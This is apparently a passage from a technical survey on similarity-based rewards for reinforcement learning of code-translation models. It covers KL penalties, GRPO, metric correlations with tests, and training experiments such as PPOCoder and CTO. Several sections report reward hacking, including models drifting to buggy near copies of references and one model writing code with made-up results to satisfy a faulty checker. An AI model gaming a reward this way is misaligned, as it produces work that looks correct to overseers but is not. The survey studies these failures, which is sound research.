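At β = 0.1, the policy's average similarity to the reference rises from 0.81 to 0.94, while its share of correct programs falls from 67% to 55%. The policy becomes 55 times as likely to produce A as B, because B's style is unfamiliar, but only 1.2 times as likely to produce A as C, which has a bug. A perfect pass/fail reward leaves A and B equally likely and reduces C's probability to about two in 100,000.

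With the weakest penalty, correctness recovers to 88%, but only because A happens to score slightly higher than C. If those two scores were swapped, the same penalty would leave 12% of the output correct, and in both cases the output loses its variety.

GRPO pushes training towards the weak-penalty column because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. In a group with one of each program, the standard deviation is 0.18, so a β of 0.1 acts roughly like 0.018. Once B has disappeared and groups are half A and half C, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the same β acts like 0.001. The result then depends on whether the score is right about the 0.02 difference between A and C.

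### Which error costs variety

Wu and colleagues say that relying on the reference "restricts output diversity", a claim we can check with the formula for π\*. If a perfect equivalence checker compares programs with a correct reference, every correct program earns exactly 1. The exponential term then cancels in the ratio between any two correct programs, so they keep their starting probabilities relative to one another. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that training with a KL penalty has the same result if it converges, for any reward that treats all correct answers alike. Relying on the reference therefore does not by itself reduce the variety of correct programs at the optimum. Most of the lost diversity that Wu and colleagues describe must come from scoring error, which a better comparison could reduce.

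In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) study a method closely related to reference-anchored rewards. Their method shows a copy of the model one correct solution, then trains the policy towards the copy's probabilities. They prove that the optimal policy favours correct outputs that the example makes more likely, beyond any advantage those outputs had at the start. In a toy problem with 100 actions and two separate groups of correct ones, GRPO with a pass/fail reward kept both groups for every positive β, while training on demonstrations collapsed onto one group at every β they tried.

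The parallel is limited because Nicolicioiu and colleagues drew their examples from the model's own correct outputs, so whatever was already common became more common. A stored reference favours its human author's approach, which the model may seldom use. Similarity training can therefore make a rare approach common, although the model still ends up with one approach.

Even a perfect checker does not guarantee variety in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that maximising average reward without a KL penalty favours outputs that are already common, even when rewards are equal, because each output's update is multiplied by its own probability. Suppose one correct program starts at 40%, another at 20% and a wrong one at 40%. Under the paper's equations, when the wrong program has fallen to 2%, the correct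 ones are at 84% and 14%. A KL penalty would eventually restore their original two-to-one ratio, but many training runs omit it or stop too early.

Even with the penalty, the network may be unable to represent π\*. In that case, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β will drive the policy towards a handful of valid outputs, because the network can still represent a policy like that. A large β, however, can leave many problems unsolved. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) varied β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model trained with pass/fail rewards. On a task called PantryPlan, the model trained with the strongest penalty kept its initial variety and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the model trained with the same setting solved only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that instead retrained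 on correct solutions found earlier.

An over-specified reference is the exception, because it reduces variety even when scoring is perfect. Suppose a task is to return the position of the smallest number, with no rule for ties. The reference uses `<` and returns the first position. A solution that uses `<=` returns the last, which is just as correct, but a perfect equivalence checker gives it zero. Here "equivalent to the source" has to mean "does something the task allows", and a correct reference can still produce a reference error of −1. Zhu and Kang found the same fault in mathematics, where 9% of the problems in one data set had valid answers that the stored answer left out.

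Translating code leaves less open than generating it from an English description, because the source program already determines most of the behaviour, but some freedom remains. For example, a Python program that loops over a set of words may visit them in a different order on each run, while a Java reference that uses a sorted set always visits them alphabetically. Text comparison penalizes such differences less than exact checking does, but it also hardly penalizes replacing `<` with `<=`, whether or not the change is harmless.

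### When reference mistakes average out

The bottleneck applies to the reward, but the policy still receives the source program as input and never the reference. It cannot copy a mistake in the reference that it cannot predict from x, unless it has memorised the task after many passes over the same data. Defenders of reference-anchored rewards therefore have a good reply, which can be stated precisely in the notation.

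Suppose the policy treats a family of similar source programs alike, and a share q of their references wrongly use `int`. A translation scores 1.00 against a reference with the same type and 0.95 against one with the other. Averaged over the family, the overflowing version leads the correct one by 0.05 × (2q − 1), which is negative when fewer than half the references are wrong. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the overflowing version by 0.67 when q is 10% and by 1.5 when q is 90%. Training therefore makes scattered mistakes less likely but reinforces a mistake that most of the reference writers share. Scoring with a perfect equivalence checker would make both effects much stronger, with factors of about 0.0003 and 3,000.

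Work on faulty pass/fail rewards supports the distinction between scattered and shared mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies and conclude that how errors are structured matters more than how often they occur. If a checker randomly accepts a share ρ⁺ of bad answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of good ones, the training signal shrinks to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ of its size but keeps its direction. In one experiment they review, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, although a different model collapsed with 30% flipped.

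Averaging reduces the harm from bad references but does not remove it, and real mistakes do more harm than random flips. When Zhu and Kang trained on wrong answers that a model had produced, accuracy fell by 1.5% with a tenth of the answers wrong and by 9.8% with all of them wrong. They also corrected a sample of human-written database queries, more than half of which had errors. Training on the original versions gave accuracy 5–12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

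A similarity score gives the same program the same score every time, so repeated attempts don't cancel its errors. The errors also lean the same way across tasks, favoring near copies of the reference over rewrites. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors on long decimal sums. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker also accepted wrong sums that were close to the right one, performance rose and then stuck below the level reached with a perfect checker. By about step 50 nearly every output earned the reward, which left little signal for further improvement. Of the errors they tested, this one is closest to that of a similarity score, which gives near misses almost full marks.

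Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound working, and its accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model wrote code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcome depended on whether the rewarded habit interfered with solving the task. For code, copying the reference's general style is probably harmless, but preferring a familiar loop to an unusual correct fix is not.

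### Several references, and groups in which everything fails

Developers can reduce the bias against rewrites by storing several references and using the highest similarity. If the invented example had a second reference in B's style, B would also score 0.95. At β = 0.1, the shares would become 35% for A, 35% for B and 29% for C. This would restore variety and raise correct output to 71%, but the model would still produce C, the buggy near copy.

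Taking the highest similarity also gives full marks to a copy of any faulty reference. If one reference in ten is wrong, independently of the others, a set of five contains at least one bad one 41% of the time. Averaging the five scores would limit that harm but would favour programs that sit between the references in style. Getting several references for each problem is also difficult. The APPS collection of programming problems, on which Shojaee and colleagues trained, has 23 solutions per problem on average, but it also has 21 tests per problem, so similarity scores are least needed there.

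The best argument for similarity is that it can help training reach the optimum when correct programs are rare. Suppose a correct program has a starting probability of one in a thousand. With a perfect pass/fail reward and β = 0.1, π\* gives it 96%. But at the start, 98% of groups of sixteen attempts would contain no correct one, and in those groups only a similarity score gives the policy anything to learn from. The example above doesn't contradict this, because A and B were already common there. The example also supports the advice of Masud and colleagues to keep tests as the main reward and use similarity only to fill the gaps.

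### Optimising an imperfect measure

In the invented example, similarity rises as correctness falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people or machines optimise for it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found across many simulated environments that pursuing an imperfect reward often helps up to a critical point and then does harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tracked the same rise and fall in language models as their KL distance from the starting policy grew. The peak came at a consistent distance within one training method, but different methods used up that distance very differently, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

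*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four shapes the curve can take: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. The invented example falls and then rises, with its low point of 55% near β = 0.14. The paper's claim that the curve turns at most once is too strong. With four equally likely programs that score 1.00 (wrong), 0.99 (correct), 0.90 (wrong) and 0 (correct), the correct share goes from 50% down to 37%, up to 42% and then down to zero as β shrinks. A developer who sees test results improve as the penalty weakens therefore can't assume they will keep improving.

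How far a KL penalty protects against a bad reward depends on the kind of error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are occasionally enormous, a policy can earn unlimited reward while staying close to the starting model and doing no better at the real task. A score between 0 and 1 rules out that case. The paper also gives a theorem under which true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, but it does not carry over to code. It assumes that quality has no upper limit and that the error is independent of quality. Correctness stops at 1, and the error depends on correctness because the score is too low for correct rewrites and too high for buggy near copies.

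A more usable guarantee comes from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). It bounds the true improvement from below, using the correlation ρ between the score and true quality under the starting policy. With rewards on a standard scale, the bound is

ρ · (average score) − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − (average score)²)

where χ² measures how far the policy has moved. A high correlation makes the gain term larger and the loss term smaller, while movement that does not raise the score only adds to the loss. In the invented example, the correlation between similarity and correctness is −0.46, so the bound promises nothing.

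## How well the scores track working code: comparisons with human ratings and tests

In the previous section's invented example, similarity and correctness had a correlation of −0.46. Published correlations on real programs are positive, but range from near zero to almost 1. Most of this variation comes from whether the researchers compared whole systems or single programs, and whether they used human ratings or test results.

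### Averages over whole systems

Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU on three tasks: writing Java methods from descriptions, translating Java into C#, and repairing Java bugs. Ten judges who knew both languages rated the outputs for 50 inputs from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Each input had four outputs, one per system, although bug repair had only three systems. In translation, one of the four "systems" was human programmers. The Pearson correlations with the ratings, where 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, were:

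| | Writing from a description | Translation | Bug repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |

Each figure is a correlation between system averages, so the translation column is based on four points. The four systems had average CodeBLEU scores of 45.7, 61.1, 82.7 and 84.8, and average ratings of 3.25, 3.77, 4.04 and 4.25. With four points, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.970 runs from 0.13 to above 0.99. With three points, the standard formula gives no interval. This is too little data to show that CodeBLEU is better than BLEU or to support the recommended weights, which raised the translation figure from 0.970 to 0.975.

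The exact-match row is the best reason for caution. Across four translation systems, exact match agreed with the human ratings about as well as CodeBLEU did, even though it is a very poor measure of whether a single program works. It gives no credit to a program that differs from the reference in any way, so it would have rejected nearly all the working translations from Lachaux and colleagues.

In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) asked how large a gap between two systems' scores has to be before people agree with the scores about which system is better. Twelve developers graded the outputs of five models on CoNaLa, a set of mostly one-line Python tasks, and four developers graded two models that wrote classes for a card game. Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so they created synthetic models by replacing some of a model's outputs with better or worse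 ones. On CoNaLa, none of the six scores tested, including BLEU and CodeBLEU, was reliable at the 95% level for gaps under five points out of 100. On the card-game classes, the threshold was two points. They found chrF, which compares short runs of characters, a better fit than BLEU or CodeBLEU.

When the gaps between systems are larger, average scores agree with test results as well as human ratings. Naik ran ten models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems with tests, and published each model's average scores and pass rate. Calculated from those averages, the correlation between CodeBLEU and pass rate is 0.97 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP. The correlations are this high partly because two models almost never produced a working program, which widened the range of results. Even so, CodeBLEU seems to do a fair job of comparing systems, which is what Ren and colleagues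 built it for.

### Why averages do not license a reward

A reward has a different job. GRPO compares several attempts at one task by one model, and agreement between averages says nothing about that comparison. Suppose three models each make four attempts at the same task, with these invented similarity scores:

| Model | Passing attempts | Failing attempts | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
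| Weak | 0.35 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Middling | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Strong | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 75% |

Across the models, the average score rises linearly with the pass rate, so their correlation is 1. If we pool the twelve attempts, the correlation between score and passing is −0.22, and within any one model it is −1. Training the middling model with GRPO, using the score as the reward, would give both working programs an advantage of −1 and both broken ones +1.

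A stronger model tends to write more working programs and also programs more like the reference. Average similarity scores can therefore rise with the share of working programs from one model to the next, even if each model's working programs score no higher than its failing ones.

Naik's data show a milder form of the same gap. Levenshtein similarity, averaged per model, correlates with the pass rate at 0.85 on HumanEval and 0.81 on MBPP, but for single outputs its correlation with passing the tests is 0.186. For CodeBERTScore, the correlations are 0.52 and 0.83 for the per-model averages and 0.162 for single outputs.

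Models with about the same average score can also write very different code. In an example from Evtikhiev and colleagues, the task was to join the strings in a list. One model answered with `set(['a','b','b'])`, which joins nothing and gets one of the strings wrong, but it received a BLEU of 48 out of 100. A model that wrote code of that quality for every task would have about the same average as one that wrote perfect code for half the tasks and scored zero on the rest.

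### Single translations against human ratings

The earliest study of single outputs in code translation tested plain BLEU on statistical translators from the 2010s. In *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, Tran et al. (2019) took 375 methods per system from nine projects that people had ported from Java to C#. One developer with more than eight years' experience in both languages rated each translation from 0 (useless) to 4 (same function as the reference). The rank correlation between BLEU and these ratings was 0.523, 0.570 and 0.658 for three systems. Tran et al. called the two lower correlations "positive but weak".

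The examples show BLEU scoring broken code too high and good code too low. One translator put an opening brace in the middle of a constructor call, which stopped the code from compiling, but the BLEU score was still 0.673. Another turned a loop over items into a loop over positions. The developer gave this translation full marks, but its BLEU score was 0.4. Part of that low score came from spacing, because the evaluator counted `IsSimilar(` as one token and `IsSimilar (` as two.

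Tran and colleagues also built a deliberately bad translator by rearranging phrases in a good translator's output in ways that left the BLEU score unchanged. The average rating, rescaled to 0–1, fell from 0.88 to 0.62.

Comparing structure exposes this kind of scrambling, and structural scores did better in their tests. For the system with the 0.523 correlation, the correlation rose to 0.820 for similarity between syntax trees and 0.910 for similarity between graphs of data and control dependences. But these figures cover only the translations for which a tree or graph could be built (239 of 375 for the graphs), so they leave out the hardest cases to score. The result partly supports CodeBLEU's structural half, though CodeBLEU counts matching fragments and does not compare whole graphs.

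Later studies of language models gave the same warning. Naik reports that Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper on Codex, an early OpenAI code model, found that programs with the wrong behaviour can have higher BLEU scores than programs equivalent to the reference. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) checked 100 ChatGPT code translations by hand and found 59 equivalent to the reference. The figure was 31 for programs written from English descriptions. The paper concluded that a higher CodeBLEU score does not necessarily mean the code is functionally equivalent.

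### Single programs against tests

The best results for a reference-based score come from Zhou and colleagues' evaluation of CodeBERTScore. They used programs that Codex had written for HumanEval problems in four languages, and ran tests to decide which ones worked. They measured agreement between the score and the test results with Kendall's τ, comparing outputs only with other outputs for the same problem. Their τ is the share of pairs that the score orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly, counting only pairs in which one program passes and the other fails.

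| Kendall's τ with passing tests | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.496 | 0.175 | 0.366 | 0.261 |
| METEOR | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

A τ of 0.422 means that CodeBERTScore ranked the working program above the broken one in 71% of pairs. Across the four languages, this share ranges from 66% to 78% for CodeBERTScore and from 59% to 75% for CodeBLEU. This supports the case for similarity rewards, because a score that ranks seven pairs in ten correctly would, over thousands of groups, push an untrained policy towards working code.

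It is less clear whether embeddings explain why CodeBERTScore did well. METEOR, a word-matching score from natural-language translation, did about as well. In Python, the gap between CodeBERTScore and CodeBLEU is smaller than the standard deviation across the three runs, which was 0.090 for CodeBERTScore.

Zhuo (2023), in *ICE-Score*, retested the scores on Codex outputs with up to 20 samples per problem. The average correlation within problems was 0.243 for CodeBERTScore and 0.253 for CodeBLEU, so CodeBERTScore no longer led. Both correlations are lower than those of Zhou and colleagues, probably because the two papers calculated Kendall's τ differently. Zhuo used the SciPy library, whose Kendall function corrects for ties by default, and this shrinks τ when the outcome is only pass or fail. If half of a problem's 20 samples pass, a τ of 0.40 under the formula of Zhou and colleagues becomes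 about 0.29.

CodeBERTScore still correlated better than CodeBLEU with developers' grades for usefulness in Zhuo's comparison on CoNaLa (0.500 against 0.292). CoNaLa's one-line answers give CodeBLEU little structure to compare, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that people who grade code by reading it give credit for code they could easily fix, and embeddings capture ease of fixing better than correctness.

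Naik also found that, across ten models and two benchmarks, CodeBERTScore had a correlation of only 0.162 with passing the tests. Its Kendall's τ with Levenshtein similarity, which Naik treats as a measure of editing effort, was 0.72. Contrary to Zhou and colleagues, Naik concludes that CodeBERTScore is not a reliable stand-in for correctness.

The two studies' results are closer than they appear. If the scores of passing and failing programs followed bell curves of equal width, Naik's correlation of 0.162 would mean that the passing program scored higher in about 59% of pairs with one passing and one failing program. Zhou and colleagues found 71% for Python. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Naik pooled one output per problem from each of ten models, so differences between problems and between models affected the correlation. On HumanEval, StarChat2 had the lowest average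 CodeBERTScore of the ten models, 0.500, but solved 36.6% of the problems, while CodeLLaMA averaged 0.705 and solved 1.8%. Such differences between models lower a pooled correlation but don't affect a comparison of two attempts by the same model.

In smaller differences, Zhou and colleagues tuned the network layer for each language and used F3, which gives more weight to recall, while Naik used F1. Zhou and colleagues also gave the network the task description, which raised τ only from 0.50 to 0.52 in their own comparison. GRPO compares one policy's attempts at one task, so their design is closer to training than Naik's, and 71% is the fairer of the two estimates.

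Pooling attempts from different problems can also inflate a correlation. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, trained a model without stored solutions. They took the program structure that the model produced most often and rewarded other attempts mainly for textual similarity to it. With 32 attempts per HumanEval problem, the reward correlated at 0.37 to 0.41 with passing the tests. That is more than twice Naik's figure, although the majority program passed only 54% to 65% of the time. On an easy problem, most attempts are alike and most are right, so an attempt can score well and pass because the problem was easy. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which would remove that part of the correlation.

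A dense signal is not necessarily accurate. Naik counted how often two models' outputs for the same problem received the same score. The outputs tied in 98.8% of comparisons under exact match, 7.7% under CodeBLEU and about 3% under CodeBERTScore. CodeBERTScore therefore almost always gives two programs different scores, even when their differences don't affect whether they work.

### Small edits that break a program, large edits that do not

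Correlations on sampled programs mix easy comparisons with hard ones. A more direct test is to make an edit with a known effect on a program and check the score. For this purpose, Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, built LoCaL, a set of 3,117 pairs of Python programs. In some pairs, a tiny change has broken one program, so the two look alike but behave differently. In others, GPT-4 has optimised the code, so the two behave alike but look different. Dristi and Dwyer measured how alike two programs behave by running both on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs and counting matching outputs.

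One of their example programs checks whether a text reads the same backwards by comparing mirrored characters in a loop. Negating the comparison gives a program with a surface similarity of 0.99 to the original and a functional similarity of 0. Replacing the loop with a one-line comparison against the reversed text gives a surface similarity of 0.48 and a functional similarity of 1.

Dristi and Dwyer tested CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU, CodeBERTScore and CodeScore, the last of which is a neural network trained to predict test results. They first used only code pairs that behave identically, which an ideal metric would all score the same. All four scores rose with surface similarity, and the correlations ranged from moderate to very strong. On the LoCaL dataset, their average error was 0.47 higher than on the comparison data, on a scale from 0 to 1.

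LoCaL contains hard cases by design, so the result does not show how often the scores would be wrong about a model's ordinary output. A score that is too high by the same amount for every program would still rank them correctly, so the size of the error matters less than it seems to. The palindrome case is a more serious problem because the broken program scores as far more similar to the original than the working one does.

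Changing the training data can reduce this bias. When Dristi and Dwyer added LoCaL pairs to CodeScore's training data, its error on unseen LoCaL pairs fell by up to about 85%. Wu and colleagues used the same idea when they trained their network on deliberately damaged translations.

Embeddings can pick up some small bugs. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a Java task to count how many times one string occurs in another, including overlaps. The correct candidate moves forward one character after each match, while a wrong candidate skips past the whole match and so finds "aa" twice in "aaaa" instead of three times. CodeBERTScore ranked the correct candidate higher, and METEOR ranked the wrong one higher. Zhou and colleagues picked this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

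Harmless edits are easier to test, and the results are mostly good. Naik replaced the variable names in the candidates with generic ones, which lowered the average CodeBERTScore from 0.879 to 0.847. The scores before and after had a Kendall's τ of 0.81, which Naik takes as evidence of robustness. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.81 also means that renaming reversed the order of nearly one pair in ten. Those reversals should be most common among programs with similar scores, which make up nearly all of a GRPO group late in training.

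Renaming and reformatting change the embeddings of a newer model even less. *CreativeBench* (2026) measured distances with CodeXEmbed, which represents a whole program as 2,304 numbers. Renaming one variable moved a program by 0.0008 and reformatting it by 0.0045, while solutions to the same task by different models were 0.0813 apart on average. Padding had a larger effect: lengthening a comment from 184 to 801 characters moved the program by 0.033. These tests included no edits that change behaviour. If reversing a comparison also moves a program by only a few thousandths, the stability that seems useful here would hide the bug.

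In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 14 current embedding models and found that those that keep more information about style and structure tend to be worse at grouping programs by what they do. Models that were equally good at finding related programs could respond very differently to the same harmless edit, so a developer can't infer one from the other. They tested the grouping with labels such as "dynamic programming" and "graph traversal". A correct solution and a buggy one usually share such a label, so a model that excels at this grouping may still be poor at telling them apart.

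Distinguishability, a popular summary of these abilities, deserves little weight. It is the average score of equivalent pairs divided by the average score of non-equivalent pairs. On Java programs, CodeBERTScore reached 9.56, against 5.96 for CrystalBLEU. Zhou and colleagues then increased CodeBERTScore's ratio to 120,000 by raising their score to a high power, which leaves every ranking unchanged.

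### Language models as judges of equivalence

Strong enough large language models now judge whether two programs do the same thing much better than the scores above. In Zhuo's 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 rated each program from 0 to 4. When it saw the reference, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.330 with passing the tests, compared with 0.253 for CodeBLEU. Without the reference, the correlation was 0.336, so the reference did not help it compare programs for the same problem.

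Weaker judges fail in ways that matter for training. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) describes one model that called almost every pair of programs equivalent, so it recognised practically every equivalent pair but under 3% of the non-equivalent ones. Used as a reward, it would give nearly every attempt the same mark. In another case, Mistral correctly identified the algorithms in two correct solutions to a programming-contest problem but failed to conclude that the programs were equivalent.

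*SCRBench* (2026) applies sequences of edits to a program and asks models whether the result is still equivalent. The accuracy of weaker models can fall as the sequence grows, and some of them favour one answer. Stronger models score close to the maximum. This changes the argument over reference-anchored rewards, because a developer who can afford a strong judge can remove much of the scoring error. The reference error remains, since the judge still compares the program with a reference that may be wrong. The scores that take little compute, which are what make training without tests attractive, still have both errors.

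### What happens to a correlation under training

All these studies describe programs as models happened to write them. Training changes which programs a model writes, and the correlation changes with them.

Suppose that 40% of a policy's programs are correct and score 0.90, 5% are near copies of the reference with a bug and also score 0.90, and the other 55% are badly wrong and score 0.40. The correlation between score and correctness is 0.90, higher than any that these studies found between a score and test results on single programs. Training on similarity first removes the low-scoring programs, which raises the share of correct programs from 40% to 89%. The remaining programs all score the same, so the score no longer distinguishes the correct ones from the one in nine that still has a bug.

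If the buggy near copies score 0.91 instead, the correlation at the start is still about 0.90 and the early gains are the same. But with a weak enough KL penalty, training continues until almost every program has the bug. A validation study before training could not distinguish these two cases, because they differ only in how the score ranks a small group of near misses.

The lower bound at the end of the previous section guarantees an improvement only while χ², the measure of how far the policy has moved, is below the square of the average score gain, divided by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of ρ = 0.9, χ² can be up to 5.3 times the squared gain. With ρ = 0.4, roughly what Yang and colleagues measured, the limit is 1.19 times the squared gain, and with Naik's 0.162 it is 1.03 times. Since χ² is never less than the squared gain, the bound guarantees an improvement at these low correlations only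 if almost all of the policy's movement goes into raising the score.

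## Training experiments on code translation

Correlations measured before training can't settle whether training on a similarity score will help, so this section looks at models trained with one. There are two main experiments for code translation. PPOCoder (2023), whose reward earlier sections used as an example, adds similarity scores to the compiler's result. CTO, which Wu and colleagues published in 2026, is closer to a controlled test because they changed only the similarity score.

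### PPOCoder

Shojaee and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5, a code model released in 2021, on XLCoST separately for each pair of languages, then trained it further with PPO. They kept only pairs of programs that both compile, which left 4,811 training pairs for Java and Python. They sampled ten translations of each source program from the policy, and more for language pairs that involve C or PHP. Because there were no tests to run, the reward for each translation was the compiler's +1 or −1 plus its two structural match scores, minus a KL penalty with β = 0.01.

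Masud and colleagues describe the two match scores as shaping, meaning extra guidance added to a main reward. That description fits this version well because each match score lies between 0 and 1, so before the KL penalty a translation that compiles earns at least 1 and one that doesn't earns at most 1. Similarity therefore only ranks programs with the same compilation result. Among programs that compile, however, it is the only thing that ranks them. If the array-minimum function from earlier sections were the target, the incorrect version that returns the largest number would earn the full 3.0, and the correct `min` version would earn 1.27.

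The share of translations that compile rose by an average of 6.1 to 22.2 percentage points within groups of language pairs that share a language. For Java to Python, it rose from 60.6% to 92.1%, though for Python "compiles" means only that the program has valid syntax. Average CodeBLEU for the same groups hardly changed, with differences between −0.6 and +0.8 points out of 100.

The flat CodeBLEU score is odd, because training directly rewarded syntax match and data-flow match, which make up half the score when its components are weighted equally. A large rise would have been partly circular for the same reason. Shojaee and colleagues reasonably take the steady score as a sign that the policy had not simply learned to write short programs that compile easily, but it is not evidence that the translations behave like their sources. The steady score also suggests that training stopped far from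 the optimum of its own reward, because with β = 0.01, even a small advantage in similarity would dominate the formula for π\*.

Shojaee and colleagues also trained versions of the Java-to-Python model with some of the reward terms missing. All of them kept the KL penalty.

| Reward terms | Translations that compile |
|---|---|
| No reward training | 60.6% |
| Data flow | 67.4% |
| Data flow and compiler | 73.2% |
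| Syntax | 80.1% |
| Syntax and compiler | 87.4% |
| Syntax and data flow | 87.9% |
| All three | 92.1% |

Training on similarity to the reference, without compiler feedback, raised the compile rate from 60.6% to 87.9%. Adding compiler feedback raised it by another 4.2 points, and Shojaee and colleagues call the gain from the compiler signal alone minor. This is good evidence that a model can learn from a graded score where an all-or-nothing one is too sparse. In this case the policy learned grammar, because every reference compiled and moving towards the references' syntax trees meant moving away from syntax errors.

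Checking how translated code behaves requires running tests, and Shojaee and colleagues report those results only in an appendix. They evaluated the models trained on XLCoST on the functions from Lachaux and colleagues' test set that have unit tests. Both collections come from GeeksforGeeks, and the researchers excluded the test functions that also occur in XLCoST, about 30% of the total. Computational accuracy rose from 31.9% to 56.3% overall and improved in all six directions between C++, Java and Python.

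Most of that gain came from programs that had previously failed to compile. Compile errors fell from 43.2% of translations to 13.3%, while the share that ran but gave a wrong answer rose from 10.0% to 13.4%. Among translations that compiled, the share that passed rose from 56% to 65%, so the policy improved more than its syntax. The results were least encouraging for Python to C++, where 26 more translations per hundred compiled but only 13 more passed, and the share with wrong answers doubled to 23.2%.

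Shojaee and colleagues ran these translation tests only with the full reward, so it is unknown how many of the 24 points came from similarity and how many from the compiler.

### A second team's run of PPOCoder

Jana, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *CoTran*, trained PPOCoder to compare it with their own translator. Their dataset, AVATAR-TC, has over 57,000 pairs of whole Java and Python programs with human-written tests. Its test set has 1,746 programs, several times as many as the other test sets in this section.

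| | Passes tests | Compiles | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python, fine-tuned CodeT5 | 40.95% | 92.84% | 55.34 |
| Java to Python, PPOCoder | 44.27% | 93.47% | 55.16 |
| Python to Java, fine-tuned CodeT5 | 33.79% | 68.84% | 57.64 |
| Python to Java, PPOCoder | 37.11% | 59.62% | 55.04 |

PPOCoder produced 58 more working programs in each direction, while CodeBLEU fell slightly. This run counts against the critics' first claim, which predicts that resemblance will rise while behaviour lags behind. Strangely, the Python-to-Java model's programs compiled 9 points less often after training that rewarded it for compiling code. Jana and colleagues don't explain this drop, and they didn't train a version of PPOCoder without the similarity terms.

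The researchers object that the reward has flat stretches. They cut off a Java function that reverses an integer at different lengths and plotted each reward term against the length. The compiler term and both match scores stayed constant when the fragment was nearly empty or nearly complete, so the policy would get the same reward for several closely related attempts. A similarity score that counts whole subtrees therefore gives a less dense reward than it appears to.

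Jana and colleagues replaced all three terms with a compiler reward that depends on how far into the program the first error occurs. They conclude that it works better than PPOCoder's reward because their model passes more tests (47.02% and 42.78% in the two translation directions). But their model also started higher because it used their own tokenizer. PPOCoder gained 3.3 points over its starting point in both directions, while the model trained with the compiler reward gained 2.5 and 2.4.

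The new reward also depends on the reference. To stop the policy from writing a trivial program that compiles, Jana and colleagues multiply the compiler reward by a bell curve centred on the reference's length, with a standard deviation of a quarter of that length. The correct `min` program has 11 tokens against the reference's 27, so its reward would be cut to 6%, or 0.12 out of 2. A program of the right length that fails to compile because of an error near the end would get almost 1.

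### How CTO works

CTO has two parts, a network that scores translations and a way of using the score in training.

The network is Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B, a general embedding model. Wu and colleagues trained it further on triples made from XLCoST: a source program x, its reference translation y⁺, and several altered references y⁻ into which another language model, Qwen3-8B, had put subtle errors. Logical errors were the largest category. Training lowers this loss:

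−log [ e^(cos(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( e^(cos(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(x, y⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here cos is the cosine between two embeddings, the sum runs over the altered references, and τ sets how sensitive the loss is to small differences. Suppose τ is 0.05, the true reference has a cosine of 0.90 with the source, and a single altered copy has 0.88. The fraction is then 0.60 and the loss 0.51. Lowering the altered copy's cosine to 0.70 raises the fraction to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02. The loss therefore trains the network to detect the kind of one-character bug that CodeBLEU overlooks.

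Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned the translator on XLCoST and sampled ten translations of each source program. They used a compiler to split these into a pass set and a fail set. They then picked one program from each set, choosing the pair with the smallest text difference to isolate what broke the compilation. The program that compiles is always the preferred one.

The semantic score enters as a margin. Wu and colleagues define the total reward as w times a compiler reward plus (1 − w) times the semantic reward, with w = 0.5. The optimal policy π\* ties the total reward to the policy's probabilities, so the compiler reward equals the total minus the semantic share, divided by w. Putting that into DPO's loss gives

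−log σ( (β/w)·d − ((1 − w)/w)·m )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity d measures how far training has raised the preferred program's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, and m is the preferred program's semantic score minus the rejected one's. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) had already used this form of loss to train language models on several objectives at once.

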